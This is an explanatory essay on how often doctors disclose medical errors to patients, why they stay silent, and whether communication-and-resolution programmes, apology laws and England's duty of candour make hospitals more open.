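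Patients give a bleaker account. In a survey by the news organisation ProPublica, 9 percent of patients who had suffered an adverse event said the medical organisation had disclosed the harm voluntarily, and another 9 percent said it had done so only when forced. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians rarely apologize after patient adverse events, survey finds* adds that 11.4 percent of patients or relatives had received an apology. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and not every adverse event involves an error, so the true rate of disclosure may well be higher.

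Doctors' and patients' answers could also both be accurate. A doctor who made ten errors and disclosed one can truthfully report having disclosed an error, while the other nine patients report hearing nothing. Asking doctors whether they have "ever" disclosed a mistake can't measure how often patients learn of one.

### Mentioning the event but not the error

Many doctors disclose errors only partially. They mention the event but don't say that it was an error, or they leave out how it caused the harm. In 2003 Thomas Gallagher of the University of Washington and colleagues reported on 13 focus groups, which included 52 patients and 46 doctors, according to AAPC, an organisation for medical coders. The doctors agreed in principle with disclosing harmful errors but said that they "choose their words carefully", as PSNet's *Patients' and physicians' attitudes regarding the disclosure of medical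 errors* (2011) notes.

Some of this caution came from doctors' employers. In the University of Washington's *Doctors should consider providing more information to patients about medical errors* (2003), Gallagher said that hospitals sometimes told doctors to disclose an error without saying anything that implied blame. A doctor would find it hard to follow that instruction and still give an honest account of a tenfold overdose.

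Gallagher and colleagues then surveyed 2,637 doctors in Missouri, Washington state and Canada for *Choosing your words carefully* (2006). Each doctor read one of four cases of serious error and chose what they would tell the patient from a set of scripted statements. Fifty-six percent chose statements that mentioned the adverse event but not the error, and 42 percent would say explicitly that an error had occurred. Nineteen percent would volunteer nothing about the cause, and 63 percent would give no specific information about how to prevent the same error.

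One of Gallagher's cases involved the same overdose as Banja's, 100 units of insulin instead of 10, but the patient survived. In preliminary results reported by MDedge, a medical news site, 54 percent of the doctors would give the patient both numbers, 36 percent would say "You received more insulin than you needed", and 11 percent would offer no details unless the patient asked. The quoted statement is true, but it would also be true of a dose of 11 units. Almost all of the doctors would say they were sorry, but more than half would say only that they were sorry "about what happened", which they could also say about a complication that nobody could have prevented.

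A doctor can mention both the error and the harm without linking them. PSNet describes focus groups in which administrators, doctors and nurses discussed how they would explain a hypothetical error, and often left that link unclear. Someone might tell a woman that her mother had received too much insulin and that her mother's heart had later stopped, without saying that the insulin probably caused it. The researchers proposed that a conversation should count as disclosure only if it gives the patient enough information to "connect the dots".

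Doctors who disclose only part of an error may sincerely believe they are being open. In *The intention to disclose medical errors among doctors in a referral hospital*, a Malaysian study, 50.4 percent of doctors thought they disclosed errors to their patients, but only 10.1 percent met the researchers' definition of disclosure in their answers about written cases. A looser definition would have narrowed the gap, but patients who need the facts get little help from a doctor who only thinks they have been told.

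Partial disclosure was still common a decade after Gallagher's survey. When nearly 300 American primary care doctors considered two hypothetical cases involving cancer diagnoses, most would have disclosed only partially, offering a limited apology or none and saying little or nothing about the cause. Medical Xpress' *Many primary care doctors are reluctant to talk about medical errors* (2016) reported that this fell short of national guidelines and patients' expectations.

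### When the patient is unlikely to notice

The cases in Gallagher's *Choosing your words carefully* also differed in how obvious the error would be to a patient if the doctor said nothing. Of the doctors who read about a more obvious error, 51 percent would mention it explicitly, compared with 32 percent of those who read about a less obvious one. The study used only four cases, across two branches of medicine, so some other difference between the cases may explain part of the gap.

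Other studies, however, support the same conclusion. *Ethics education for pediatric residents*, a literature review, notes that trainee paediatricians are much more likely to disclose an error that a child's parents could see for themselves. In a survey at an Italian cancer centre, *The right to be informed and fear of disclosure*, half of the doctors had never disclosed an error to a patient, and a further 22 percent had done so only because the patient asked what had happened. All of them agreed that they would expect to be informed if they were the patient.

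Gallagher and colleagues accepted that a doctor might reasonably say less about an error that did trivial harm, but the doctors they surveyed had agreed that every case was serious. The researchers concluded that basing disclosure on what the patient already knows is "not ethically defensible", according to *Doctors more likely to tell when patient knows error*. Patients who don't know about an error have more need to be told. Someone who finds a surgical sponge on an X-ray can demand an explanation, but someone whose doctor overlooked a test result may have no other way of finding out.

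Specialties differed even more, with 58 percent of medical specialists and 19 percent of surgical specialists saying they would explicitly mention the error. Yet AHRQ's *Studies reveal that error disclosure is similar among American and Canadian doctors* reports that, in a companion paper based on the same survey, surgeons were more likely than other doctors to support disclosing serious errors. The surgeons and medical specialists were responding to different cases, so the gap doesn't prove that surgeons are less candid. Together, though, the findings suggest that a doctor's support for disclosure in principle is a poor guide to what they will tell a patient.

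### Has the picture changed?

Doctors' stated attitudes toward concealing errors show no steady trend. In polls by Medscape, a website for doctors, 91 percent said in 2014 that covering up an error was never acceptable, and 78 percent said so in 2016, according to Becker's Spine Review. In 2018, 85 percent said the same of concealing a harmful mistake, according to Credentialing Resource Center's *Top ethical challenges for physicians*. In 2022 Medscape asked instead whether doctors would reveal a potentially harmful mistake, and 77 percent said yes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4,100 physicians on 2022's toughest ethical issues*. Even these small movements are hard to interpret because the wording of the questions changed.

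The best recent evidence on what doctors say comes from recordings. Grossniklaus, D'Addario and colleagues (2025), in *Error disclosure*, analysed the replies of 102 American trainees to videos of an actor playing a 58-year-old patient. Her doctors have overlooked a worrying mammogram for a year, and she now has a breast lump. She asks whether the lump was visible a year ago, becomes tearful, and then says she has lost trust in the medical system. In at least one of their three replies, 90.2 percent of the trainees apologised, 64.7 percent admitted in some form that there had been an error, and 57.8 percent acknowledged the delay.

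These figures look better than the 42 percent who would mention the error in Gallagher's survey, but the conditions favoured disclosure. The trainees were attending a teaching session on error disclosure, they were practising with a tool designed to rate them, and the patient had asked directly about the old mammogram. Even so, about a third never admitted the error. This put them at a disadvantage, because members of the public who rated the replies to the patient's first question scored trainees who accepted responsibility about half a point higher on a five-point scale.

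In *Medical Error*, an American survey of family medicine trainees, 77 percent of those who had experienced a real error (ten trainees) reported that the patient had been told. This is more than three times the proportion in Wu's survey, but only 22 trainees responded, and Wu had asked for each trainee's most significant mistake of the year.

Silence remains common elsewhere. Alupo, Izudi and Ddamulira (2026), in *Intention to disclose medical errors by healthcare providers to patients*, surveyed 166 health workers at four public facilities in Uganda in late 2024. Only 44.6 percent intended to tell patients about errors, including 20 of the 24 doctors but only 12 of the 57 nurses. Most of the older surveys asked only doctors, so they missed the staff who may have the least authority to speak.

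Young American doctors may have improved somewhat, at least in what they say when someone asks them to disclose an error. None of these studies can show that patients now hear about a larger share of the errors that harm them.

### Fear of lawsuits

Doctors often blame the law for their silence. Those in Gallagher's focus groups wanted to apologise "as one person to another" but worried that an apology would create legal liability. At the Italian cancer centre, 31 percent named legal claims as the main reason for reluctance to disclose. If lawsuits were the chief cause of silence, doctors who face fewer of them should be much more open.

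Comparing Canada with the United States partly tests whether fear of lawsuits keeps doctors silent. Both countries have fault-based malpractice systems, but patients sue Canadian doctors about a quarter as often, and malpractice insurance is much cheaper in Canada. Gallagher's companion paper still found similar attitudes and experiences among doctors in the two countries. Across both, 98 percent of doctors supported disclosing serious errors, 74 percent thought it would be very difficult, and 58 percent had done it. Canadians were somewhat more supportive and would disclose more in the written cases, but the difference was small given how much less often patients sue them.

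The test is weaker than it looks, because doctors' fear of being sued may not match the odds. A lawsuit that is only a quarter as likely can still frighten a doctor, and every Canadian doctor faced some risk. The doctors' own estimates of that risk are more direct evidence. According to PSNet's *US and Canadian physicians' attitudes and experiences regarding disclosing errors to patients* (2008), doctors' perceived risk of a lawsuit did not affect how likely they were to disclose errors, but they were more supportive of disclosure if they thought it made patients less likely to sue. Their beliefs about the effect of disclosure seem to have mattered more than how exposed to lawsuits they felt in general.

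In Kaldjian's survey, doctors who had been through malpractice litigation were no less inclined to disclose errors than those who had not. In the Malaysian study, 58.7 percent of doctors thought the patient in an insulin overdose case would probably sue, yet 50.7 percent said they would still disclose the error. Both results rest on what doctors said they would do, and doctors usually disclose less often than they say they would.

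Doctors were also reluctant to tell patients about errors long before modern liability systems gave them much reason to fear the courts. Kelly and Quick (2019) trace this reluctance in a history of candour in medicine, which is cited in *Promoting quality improvement*, an article on clinical audits. Over the period they studied, the profession came to favour frankness between colleagues, because doctors could learn from one another's mistakes, but never agreed that patients deserved the same. Most of Wu's trainees likewise told another doctor about their mistake, but few told the patient.

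Staff can fear the financial consequences of disclosing a mistake even when they are unlikely to face a court. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Relationship Between Barriers to Medical Error Disclosure and Patient Safety Culture*, surveyed 792 nurses in four hospitals in south-western China. On a scale from 1 to 5, financial concerns were the highest-scoring barrier to disclosure, at 3.28, followed by psychological barriers at 3.13. Lack of confidence and knowledge scored 2.62. Although nurses in these hospitals often took no part in the conversation with the patient, they could face public criticism, administrative penalties and demands to contribute to compensation. Such consequences could give nurses good reason to stay silent even in a country with few malpractice suits.

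Fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence. A fifth of American doctors admitted that it had kept them quiet about a mistake within a single year. But it explains too little of the silence to expect that removing the threat of lawsuits would solve the problem.

### Shame and lack of training

Kaldjian and colleagues tried to list everything that encourages or discourages disclosure. They found 91 factors in a review of more than 300 papers and added 27 from focus groups. They sorted these into four kinds of responsibility that favour disclosure (to the patient, oneself, the profession and the community) and four kinds of barrier. Healthcare in Europe's *Medical error reporting* lists the barriers as attitudes, uncertainties, helplessness, and fears and anxieties. The attitudes include perfectionism, and the fears include lawsuits and loss of status.

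A list like this cannot show which barrier matters most. But Kaldjian argued in *Malpractice fear only one barrier to disclosing errors* (2006) that even if malpractice litigation no longer existed, doctors would still face "an enormous hurdle", because people who went into medicine to help would have to accept that they had hurt someone.

After their mistakes, 81 percent of Wu's trainees felt remorse and 72 percent felt guilty, while only 28 percent feared negative repercussions. Guilt about an act can lead someone to confess it, and Gallagher found that doctors who felt responsible for an error would disclose more. Shame, the feeling that the error exposes one as a bad doctor, is more likely to make a person hide it.

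Few surveys separate excuse from fear, and people may be reluctant to admit that they fear shame. In *Breaking the Silence*, a survey of nurses in Saudi Arabia, fear of shame scored lowest among the psychological barriers and fear of losing the patient's trust scored highest. The Italian doctors also named loss of trust slightly more often than legal claims. Worry about trust may be sincere, but it is also a more flattering answer to give on a questionnaire than fear of shame or legal claims.

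Of the reasons for staying silent, lack of training is the easiest for a doctor to admit, and there is good evidence that training is scarce. For *Residents' perspectives on their training in managing errors in health care* (2025), Malling, Skipper and colleagues held focus groups with 22 Danish trainees. The teaching they remembered was mostly about complaints law and the reporting system, not how to talk to a patient. One recalled asking a senior colleague for help disclosing an error. The colleague did the talking, while the trainee stood in the corner "like a little naughty schoolboy" and learned a great deal from listening.

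Training can improve how clinicians disclose errors, but it is less clear whether it makes them more likely to do so. Grossniklaus and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which trainees who received feedback on their recorded disclosures earned higher ratings the next time. In Uganda, trained staff were more likely to intend to disclose errors, but the association was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for profession, supervision and other factors. Supportive supervision was still associated with roughly three times the odds of intending to disclose. Good supervisors may make it safer to speak, but clinics that are already open about errors may also have better supervisors.

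Fear and shame also explain better than inexperience why doctors say less about errors that patients are unlikely to notice. A doctor who doesn't know how to disclose errors should be equally clumsy with visible and hidden ones. But a hidden error threatens the doctor's reputation and the hospital's finances only once somebody mentions it.

### Can a survey detect an excuse?

Fear and shame give doctors a motive for silence, but almost all of these doctors believe in disclosure, so hiding an error out of fear alone means breaking a rule they accept. An excuse of the kind Banja collected, such as deciding that "more insulin than you needed" is honest enough, lets them hide the error without thinking they have broken the rule. This would explain the Malaysian doctors who thought they disclosed errors but mostly did not. It would also fit Gallagher's finding about responsibility, because a doctor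 who has blamed the nurse or the system has less to confess.

There is little direct evidence of excuses. Of the trainees whom Grossniklaus and colleagues recorded, only 5.9 percent rationalised the error to the patient and 4.9 percent minimised it, one of them by saying "It may not necessarily be that this year would've made a huge difference." But in this exercise, the trainees were told that a mistake had happened and had to talk about it. In a hospital, an excuse would matter most earlier, when a doctor is deciding whether there is anything to disclose.

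Questionnaires also miss mistakes that doctors have explained away to themselves. Wu and colleagues asked trainees for mistakes for which they felt responsible, and Kaldjian asked doctors whether they had ever made a mistake and kept it from the patient. Doctors who had hidden a mistake out of fear knew about it and could report it, but those who had convinced themselves that an overdose was a complication, or the pharmacist's fault, would have had nothing to report. The more convincing the excuse, the less likely the doctor is to report the mistake, so these figures probably understate both the number of concealed errors and the role of excuses in concealing them.

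## Does apologising and offering payment make hospitals more open?

A communication-and-resolution programme is a hospital policy of telling patients about harm, investigating it, apologising and offering payment where care fell short. Hospitals that have run one thoroughly have not faced more claims, and some have faced fewer. It is much less certain that more of their patients hear about errors, because researchers have mostly measured lawsuits and costs.

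*Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher, 2026) traces these programmes to the late 1990s, when some American hospitals began urging staff to tell patients about harm and apologise. The University of Michigan and a few others then began offering money as well. Before these programmes, many hospitals chose to "deny and defend". Administrators who feared a lawsuit often followed legal advice and told clinicians to stop talking to the family, according to UW Medicine's *National effort to improve responses to patient harm* (2026).

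### How a programme works

*Ensuring successful implementation of communication-and-resolution programmes* (Mello, Roche and colleagues, 2020) describes the version of these programmes that six Massachusetts hospitals adopted. The process begins when a clinician, patient or lawyer tells the hospital's risk management office about an adverse event. The event qualifies if the harm prolonged a hospital stay, required an invasive procedure or led to at least three outpatient visits (Duff-Brown, 2017, *In patient injury cases, revealing facts, offering apology …*).

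This threshold depends on whether the patient was harmed, not whether anyone made an error. Mrs. Jones's mother, in Banja's insulin case, would meet it even if people disagreed about whether the dose was a mistake. A doctor who says "I don't know that this really was an error" may be right, but this doubt is no longer a reason to keep the event from the risk management office.

The office then offers the clinician coaching for the conversation and support from a colleague, which should help with inexperience and shame. Someone talks to the patient or family and notes the conversation in the medical record. The conversation happens before the investigation, so staff can't use uncertainty about the cause as a reason to say nothing.

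Families may still hear nothing more for weeks while the hospital investigates, and feel dismissed. In *Guilt, fear after medical error can be bridged* (2007), Banja suggests giving them the name and number of someone they can reach at any hour. If they ask which nurse gave the wrong drug, he would say that the hospital doesn't yet know exactly what part the nurse played and will tell them when it does.

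Risk or safety staff lead the investigation, sometimes with outside reviewers. They decide whether the harm was serious, whether medical care caused it, and whether that care fell below the professional standard. If all three are true, the case goes to the hospital's liability insurer, which does its own review. The doctor who gave the insulin may still believe that the patient had a weak heart or was going to die anyway, or that the nurse misread the order, but other people judge those claims.

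The people who judge these cases have an interest in the outcome, since the hospital or its insurer has to pay if they find against it. The Massachusetts hospitals tried to limit this problem by writing flow charts that set out which events to include and what to do next. One hospital leader told Mello and colleagues that it helped to point to the algorithm instead of saying "Because A said so".

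The hospital and its insurer then tell the family they may bring in a lawyer, and arrange a meeting. They explain what the investigation found and ask what the family needs. If care fell short and caused serious harm, they apologise and offer compensation without waiting for a claim. This addresses the fear of lawsuits, because a family with an explanation and a fair offer has less reason to go to court.

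If the investigation finds no error, the hospital explains why and refuses to pay compensation. At Michigan, it then defends any claim vigorously. Doctors need to know that the hospital can refuse, or they might expect every complication they report to lead to an admission of fault. Refusals are also common, because reviewers found that care had met the standard in about three-quarters of the Massachusetts events. Hospitals sometimes waived a bill or gave the family meal vouchers even when they owed no compensation.

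American doctors also worry that a settlement will put them in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register of malpractice payments. An insurer must report any doctor on whose behalf it pays a claim. Being reported was a chief concern among the Massachusetts doctors. Michigan usually settles in the hospital's name, so its doctors rarely appear in the register. That gives them one less reason to stay silent, but makes the register less useful to hospitals checking whether a doctor they are about to hire has harmed patients elsewhere.

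In the last step, the hospital tries to prevent the same harm from happening again. The Massachusetts investigations led to new labels for high-risk drugs, radio tags for surgical sponges and coloured socks for patients likely to fall. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, argue that investigators find more safety problems, including misconduct by staff, when they don't have to wait for a lawsuit. Boothman helped to build Michigan's programme, so this is an insider's view.

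### Would telling patients create new lawsuits?

Supporters of these programmes often argue that patients sue because they suspect a cover-up, so honesty should lead to fewer lawsuits. Robert Wachter raised a problem with this argument when he interviewed Banja for AHRQ's patient safety website: many errors would never surface unless somebody disclosed them. An apology may make a family less angry if they already know about a sponge left in an abdomen, but if Mrs. Jones thinks her mother died of heart disease, she has no complaint against the hospital until someone tells her about the insulin error.

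Studdert and colleagues (2007), in *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients*, used a statistical model and concluded that disclosure would probably increase litigation. Most people injured by negligence never sue, so disclosure could prompt claims from many patients who would otherwise have done nothing. Suppose that a hospital negligently injures 100 patients and that five of them would sue without disclosure. Disclosure might persuade three of those five not to sue, but if it leads five of the other 95 to sue, the hospital faces seven lawsuits instead of five.

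The result of Studdert and colleagues' model depends on how many patients disclosure calms and how many it alerts to a possible claim, and hardly anyone had measured either when they built it. The model also covers only disclosure, whereas a communication-and-resolution programme adds an offer of money that may settle a case before it reaches court.

Still, the objection means that a fall in lawsuits in these evaluations doesn't by itself show that a hospital is open. If a hospital tells every patient about hidden errors and lawsuits fall anyway, the model was wrong about that hospital. But lawsuits could also fall at a hospital that tells only the patients who already suspect something. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how many errors the hospital found and how many of those it disclosed.

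### What happened to claims and costs

The earliest evidence comes from a veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, which adopted a policy of "extreme honesty" in 1987. A committee investigated possible malpractice and told the patient or next of kin if a staff error had caused harm. Kraman and Hamm (1999) described the hospital's experience in *Risk management*. According to California Healthline's *Honesty Can Limit Malpractice Costs*, they compared the hospital's liability payments from 1990 to 1996 with those of 35 similar veterans' hospitals, and only six paid less.

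Lexington had previously been among the quarter of hospitals in its group that paid the most, so its payments would probably have fallen somewhat in any case. Its doctors also had less to fear than most, because patients at a veterans' hospital generally have to bring malpractice claims against the federal government, not the doctor.

Michigan's results come from a more ordinary setting. In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) analysed 1,131 claims reported to the University of Michigan Health System between 1995 and 2007. The disclosure programme began in July 2001 and was fully in place by February 2003. The table compares the period before it began with the period after.

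| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits and hospital stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient visits and hospital stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Paid claims per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

Total liability costs fell by 59 percent relative to the hospital's revenue, and legal costs by 61 percent. Almost all of the improvement was in lawsuits. The small fall in claims that never became lawsuits could have been due to chance.

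The study had no comparison hospital, so it can't show that the programme caused these changes. Michigan had passed a law in 1994 that capped some damages and made patients give six months' notice before suing, and claims were falling across the state in the later years of the study. Kachalia and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing costs with the forecasts of the health system's own actuaries. Costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39 percent below the forecast, which suggests that something beyond the old trend lowered them, though a forecast is a weak substitute for a comparison hospital. The health system also employs most of its doctors and owns the company that insures them, so it didn't have to persuade an outside insurer to pay.

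The Massachusetts hospitals provide a better test. In *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism …*, Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017) followed 989 events at the six hospitals from 2013 to 2015. Only 5 percent led to a malpractice claim or lawsuit. Nine percent met the criteria for compensation, and the median payment was $75,000.

Duff-Brown quotes Mello comparing the programme's payments with a national median of about $225,000 for patients who won malpractice lawsuits in 2015. This comparison favours the programme, because patients with severe injuries are more likely to take a case all the way through the courts. The 5 percent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the same patients would have sued a hospital that told them nothing. Most of them had not been harmed by an error, and about a third had injuries that medical care had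 not caused.

For that reason Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs*, compared trends at four of the Massachusetts hospitals with trends at similar hospitals that had no programme. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four. Other outcomes did not change significantly, and liability trends did not worsen at any of the hospitals. This result is more modest than Michigan's and probably more reliable.

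AHRQ has since published a review of the evidence in *Making healthcare safer IV* (Sokol-Hessner, Stewart and colleagues, 2025). According to a summary reprinted in the New York State Dental Association's *EHC Issues Report on Patient Safety Practices* (2025), the review covered eight studies of five programmes. The most thorough programmes had fewer malpractice claims in four studies and lower legal defence costs in three, but the reviewers rated the strength of this evidence as low. They found no study of whether the programmes made patients safer. One of the reviewers, Kachalia, had led two of the eight studies, so hostility to the programmes is unlikely to explain the low rating.

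Every member of AHRQ's expert panel who voted still encouraged hospitals to adopt the most thorough programmes. Some panel members thought these programmes existed mainly to help people after an injury rather than to prevent further injuries. On that view, a hospital may have good reason to run one even if it saves no money. The evidence also makes it hard to argue that honesty would be ruinously expensive.

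### Did more patients hear about errors?

None of these results shows how often a hospital disclosed its errors. The Michigan study could not separate claims that patients started from claims that began when the hospital disclosed an error, because the hospital had stopped recording the difference. Kachalia and colleagues also tried to count the lawsuits that resulted from disclosure, which would have been the most direct test of Wachter's point, but they could not do so reliably.

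At Michigan, the number of paid claims fell by about 40 percent, and the share of claims that ended in payment fell from 50.5 to 42.8 percent. This is troubling because, if the hospital was finding hidden errors and offering to pay for them, one might expect more patients to receive money, at least at first. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledged that the drop might mean staff were not disclosing every error. They also suggested more favourable explanations, such as fewer injuries, patients who were satisfied with an apology, or lawyers who believed the hospital when it denied an error. They could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

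Internal incident reports to Michigan's risk managers did increase, from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008. Staff evidently did not stop reporting when they learned that a report might lead to a conversation with the patient. However, reports had already risen from 360 in 1998 to 2,622 in 2000, before the programme began, so the programme can't explain the whole increase. The figures also count any concern as an incident, even if the event harmed nobody.

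The University of Illinois hospital in Chicago ran a similar programme called the Seven Pillars. Lambert, Centomani and Smith (2016), in *The "Seven Pillars" Response to Patient Safety Incidents*, also found that incident reports increased. Few counts of disclosure itself exist, but the National Academy of Medicine's *More hospitals begin to apply lessons from seven pillars process* mentions more than 100 disclosure conversations at Illinois in the first two years. Staff filed more than 2,000 incident reports a year over the same period, according to McDonald, Helmchen and colleagues.

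Most incident reports in any hospital concern minor events that nobody would expect to lead to a formal meeting, so a hundred conversations out of some 4,000 reports is not necessarily a low number. To judge it, a reader would need to know how many of those events had harmed a patient and how many conversations took place before the programme. The count would still leave out errors that no one reported.

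The evidence that disclosure helps the patients who receive it is somewhat better. *Associations between organizational communication & patients’ experience of prolonged emotional impact* (Sokol-Hessner, 2025) cites an Australian survey of people aged 45 and over who had suffered an adverse event. Thirty-three percent of those who had received open disclosure felt angry, compared with 56 percent of those who had not. Those who had received it were also more likely to feel they were in good hands (68 percent against 48 percent). Rates of depression did not differ significantly.

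An American survey covered 451 people who said they had experienced an error in their own care. Those who received poor communication or none were 4.5 times more likely to report emotional effects lasting over a year, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *CARe Forum study underscores role of open communication in patient recovery*. The survey relied on memory, sometimes of events many years earlier, and nobody checked whether the errors had happened. People who are still distressed may also remember the hospital's behaviour as worse than it was. Even so, the results give little support to the excuse that telling patients would do no good.

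### When hospitals apply the programme selectively

A hospital can adopt a communication-and-resolution programme and still choose which patients benefit from it. Mello and colleagues describe five New York City hospitals that tried one. All five reported better communication with patients, but they offered compensation in only one in six cases where their own reviewers had found that substandard care caused harm. They mostly paid in what staff called "slam-dunk" cases, where the error was clear, the harm serious and the family already complaining.

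Families who complain already know or suspect that something went wrong. Mrs. Jones might have received an offer if she had asked for her mother's records and found the insulin dose, but a hospital that waited for complaints would have had little reason to approach her about money if she had accepted that her mother's heart simply failed. The New York hospitals' insurers generally preferred to wait for a formal demand, and most of the hospitals' leaders were uninterested in the programme or openly against it.

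Six facilities in Washington State put only 30 events through their programme in 20 months, or about one per facility every four months. Their leaders supported the idea but were busy with budget cuts and a new electronic records system. Insurers were again reluctant. When a doctor and a hospital had different insurers, one insurer might agree to take part while the other refused.

The Massachusetts hospitals followed their own rules more closely. To find out why, Mello and colleagues interviewed 24 people involved and took notes on 89 conference calls. Senior doctors had championed the programme, and staff went from department to department explaining it. Each of the two hospital systems had a full-time project manager who pressed colleagues for decisions on open cases. The insurers needed persuading, because their claims staff had spent their careers defending doctors. One participant described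 the change as accepting that the hospital might pay a lot of money when "we have no letter from an attorney". A hospital that accepts this is at least willing to pay for errors that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

These explanations come largely from people who ran the programme. A research grant paid for the project managers, so hospitals without a grant may find the programme harder to run. Risk managers in Massachusetts were surprised by how much extra work it took to review events they would previously have ignored.

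Selective use also makes it harder to interpret the finding that claims don't rise. A hospital that puts 30 chosen events through its programme takes little risk and learns little about what would happen if it told every affected patient. The Massachusetts hospitals handled almost a thousand events, which makes their result more convincing, but 60 of these entered the programme because a patient had already given notice of a lawsuit, and the rest entered only because someone reported them.

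American hospitals now have more reason to adopt a programme, at least on paper. In May 2026, more than 5,000 facilities had to state for the first time whether they had one, under a measure from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the largest public health insurance schemes. Thomas Gallagher, who led the surveys of what doctors would tell patients, also co-founded a centre that helps hospitals set up these programmes. He told UW Medicine that some hospitals might settle for ticking the box, and that most of those with a programme "are flying blind" about how well it works. He wants hospitals to track every harmful event and report the results to their boards. Until they do, a "yes" on the federal form won't show whether a hospital is more like those in Massachusetts or those in New York.

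### Laws that protect an apology

Many doctors worry that a lawyer will quote their apology in court. Apology laws are meant to remove this fear by barring some expressions of sympathy or fault as evidence in lawsuits. About 30 American states had such a law by 2007.

The laws differ in what they protect. Under a sympathy-only law, Mrs. Jones's lawyer could not use the sentence "I am so sorry about your mother", but could use "I am sorry that we gave her ten times the right dose." A full-protection law covers both sentences. Ohio has full protection. According to MDedge, the state's Supreme Court ruled that patients cannot use a doctor's apology in court even if it admits fault.

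A sympathy-only law protects the part of the conversation that doctors already find easiest. Many of the doctors in Gallagher's survey left out the error, and this kind of law doesn't protect them if they mention it. It could even encourage partial disclosure, since a careful hospital lawyer would tell the doctor to express sympathy without mentioning the error.

Full protection removes more of the risk, but a patient can still sue using evidence other than the apology. Once Mrs. Jones knows about the overdose, her lawyer can obtain the medication chart, question the nurse and hire an expert to say what 100 units of insulin would do. So a law meant to prevent lawsuits could lead to more of them, for the same reason that Studdert and colleagues expected disclosure to do so.

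McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, compared malpractice claims with and without apology laws. Their data came from a large national insurer and covered eight years of claims against 90 percent of the country's doctors in one specialty. Among doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. Among surgeons, they had no substantial effect on either. One possible reason is that surgical patients are more likely to notice an error without being told, so an apology reveals less.

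An earlier study by Ho and Liu found more favourable results. Using the National Practitioner Data Bank, they found that malpractice payments in 36 states with apology laws were $32,342, or 13 percent, lower than in states without one, according to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. But the Data Bank contains only cases in which someone paid, so it can't show how many patients sued and lost, or whether a law prompted more of them to sue. The insurer's records include claims that ended without payment, so McMichael and colleagues had better data on the number of lawsuits, though for only one specialty. The two studies disagree on the size of payments.

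Neither study measured how often doctors apologised or told patients about errors. If apology laws did lead to more lawsuits against some doctors, the laws may have been working, because patients may have learned about errors that doctors would otherwise have hidden. It could also mean that doctors gave clumsy, partial apologies that made patients suspicious. Data on claims can't distinguish between these possibilities.

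The Michigan and Massachusetts results don't show what an apology law would achieve by itself, because those hospitals also investigated each event, explained their findings and offered money when they were at fault. Kachalia and colleagues warned that the Michigan results might not apply to hospitals that disclose errors without offering compensation. A doctor in a state with an apology law may have no investigator, no coach and no compensation to offer the family.

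An apology law limits how lawyers can use a doctor's words, but does not by itself require the doctor to disclose a mistake. Before its hospitals began their programme, Massachusetts passed a law that protected apologies, required disclosure of adverse events and made patients wait 180 days after giving notice before they could sue. The waiting period gave hospitals time to investigate and make an offer.

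## Does a legal duty to tell patients make clinicians tell them?

Since 2014, English law has required hospitals to tell patients when something has gone wrong in their care and caused them significant harm, whereas American apology laws only make it safer to tell them. English hospitals must do this in person and then in writing. Yet the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024) reports that only 23 percent of respondents thought providers complied correctly. One difficulty is that the duty applies only to incidents that meet a legal definition, and hospital staff decide which ones do. A doctor who can no longer deny an error may still be able to claim that it falls outside the definition.

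### Why England created the duty

In the late 2000s, some patients at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands went without food, water or basic nursing. Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, the public body that ran the hospital, missed or ignored the warnings. A public inquiry led by Robert Francis, a barrister, reported in 2013 on why nobody had stopped this.

He examined the case of a 20-year-old man who died of a ruptured spleen after Stafford's emergency department had sent him home. A consultant at the hospital wrote a report criticising the man's care, but the trust did not give it to the coroner. Professional codes already told doctors to be honest with patients, but they could not govern a trust's decision to withhold a report.

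Francis therefore wanted the law to bind organisations as well as people. He recommended requiring hospitals to tell patients when the hospital believed or suspected that care had caused death or serious injury, and requiring doctors and nurses to report such beliefs or suspicions to their employer. He also wanted to make obstructing either duty a crime. The government put the new duty to patients on organisations and left individual doctors and nurses to their professional regulators.

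*Updated guidance on meeting the duty of candour*, from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, also credits a long campaign by the parents of Robbie Powell, a boy who died in 1990. In the foreword to CQC's *Regulation 20* (2015), CQC's chief executive, David Behan, cited Winterbourne View, a private hospital where staff had abused people with learning disabilities, and wrote that regulators had had no means of holding the "controlling mind" of such an organisation to account.

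### What a hospital has to do

The duty is in Regulation 20, which CQC enforces. The regulation includes a general obligation to be open with patients about their care, and it requires more specific steps after a "notifiable safety incident". An incident is notifiable if it was unintended or unexpected, it happened during care that CQC regulates, and a healthcare professional reasonably thinks it has caused, or might cause, death or severe or moderate harm, including psychological harm.

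Suppose Mrs. Jones's mother had received her 100 units of insulin in an English hospital. CQC would expect someone from the hospital to tell Mrs. Jones in person as soon as reasonably practicable, and to offer her support. That person would have to give a true account of everything the hospital knew so far, say what it still planned to find out, and apologise. The hospital would then have to put this in writing, send her the results of its enquiries and keep copies of the letters. If she did not want to talk, it would have to record its attempts to reach her.

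The hospital has to pass on what it knows at the first meeting, even if nobody can yet explain the mistake, so it has little excuse for saying that it is too early to speak.

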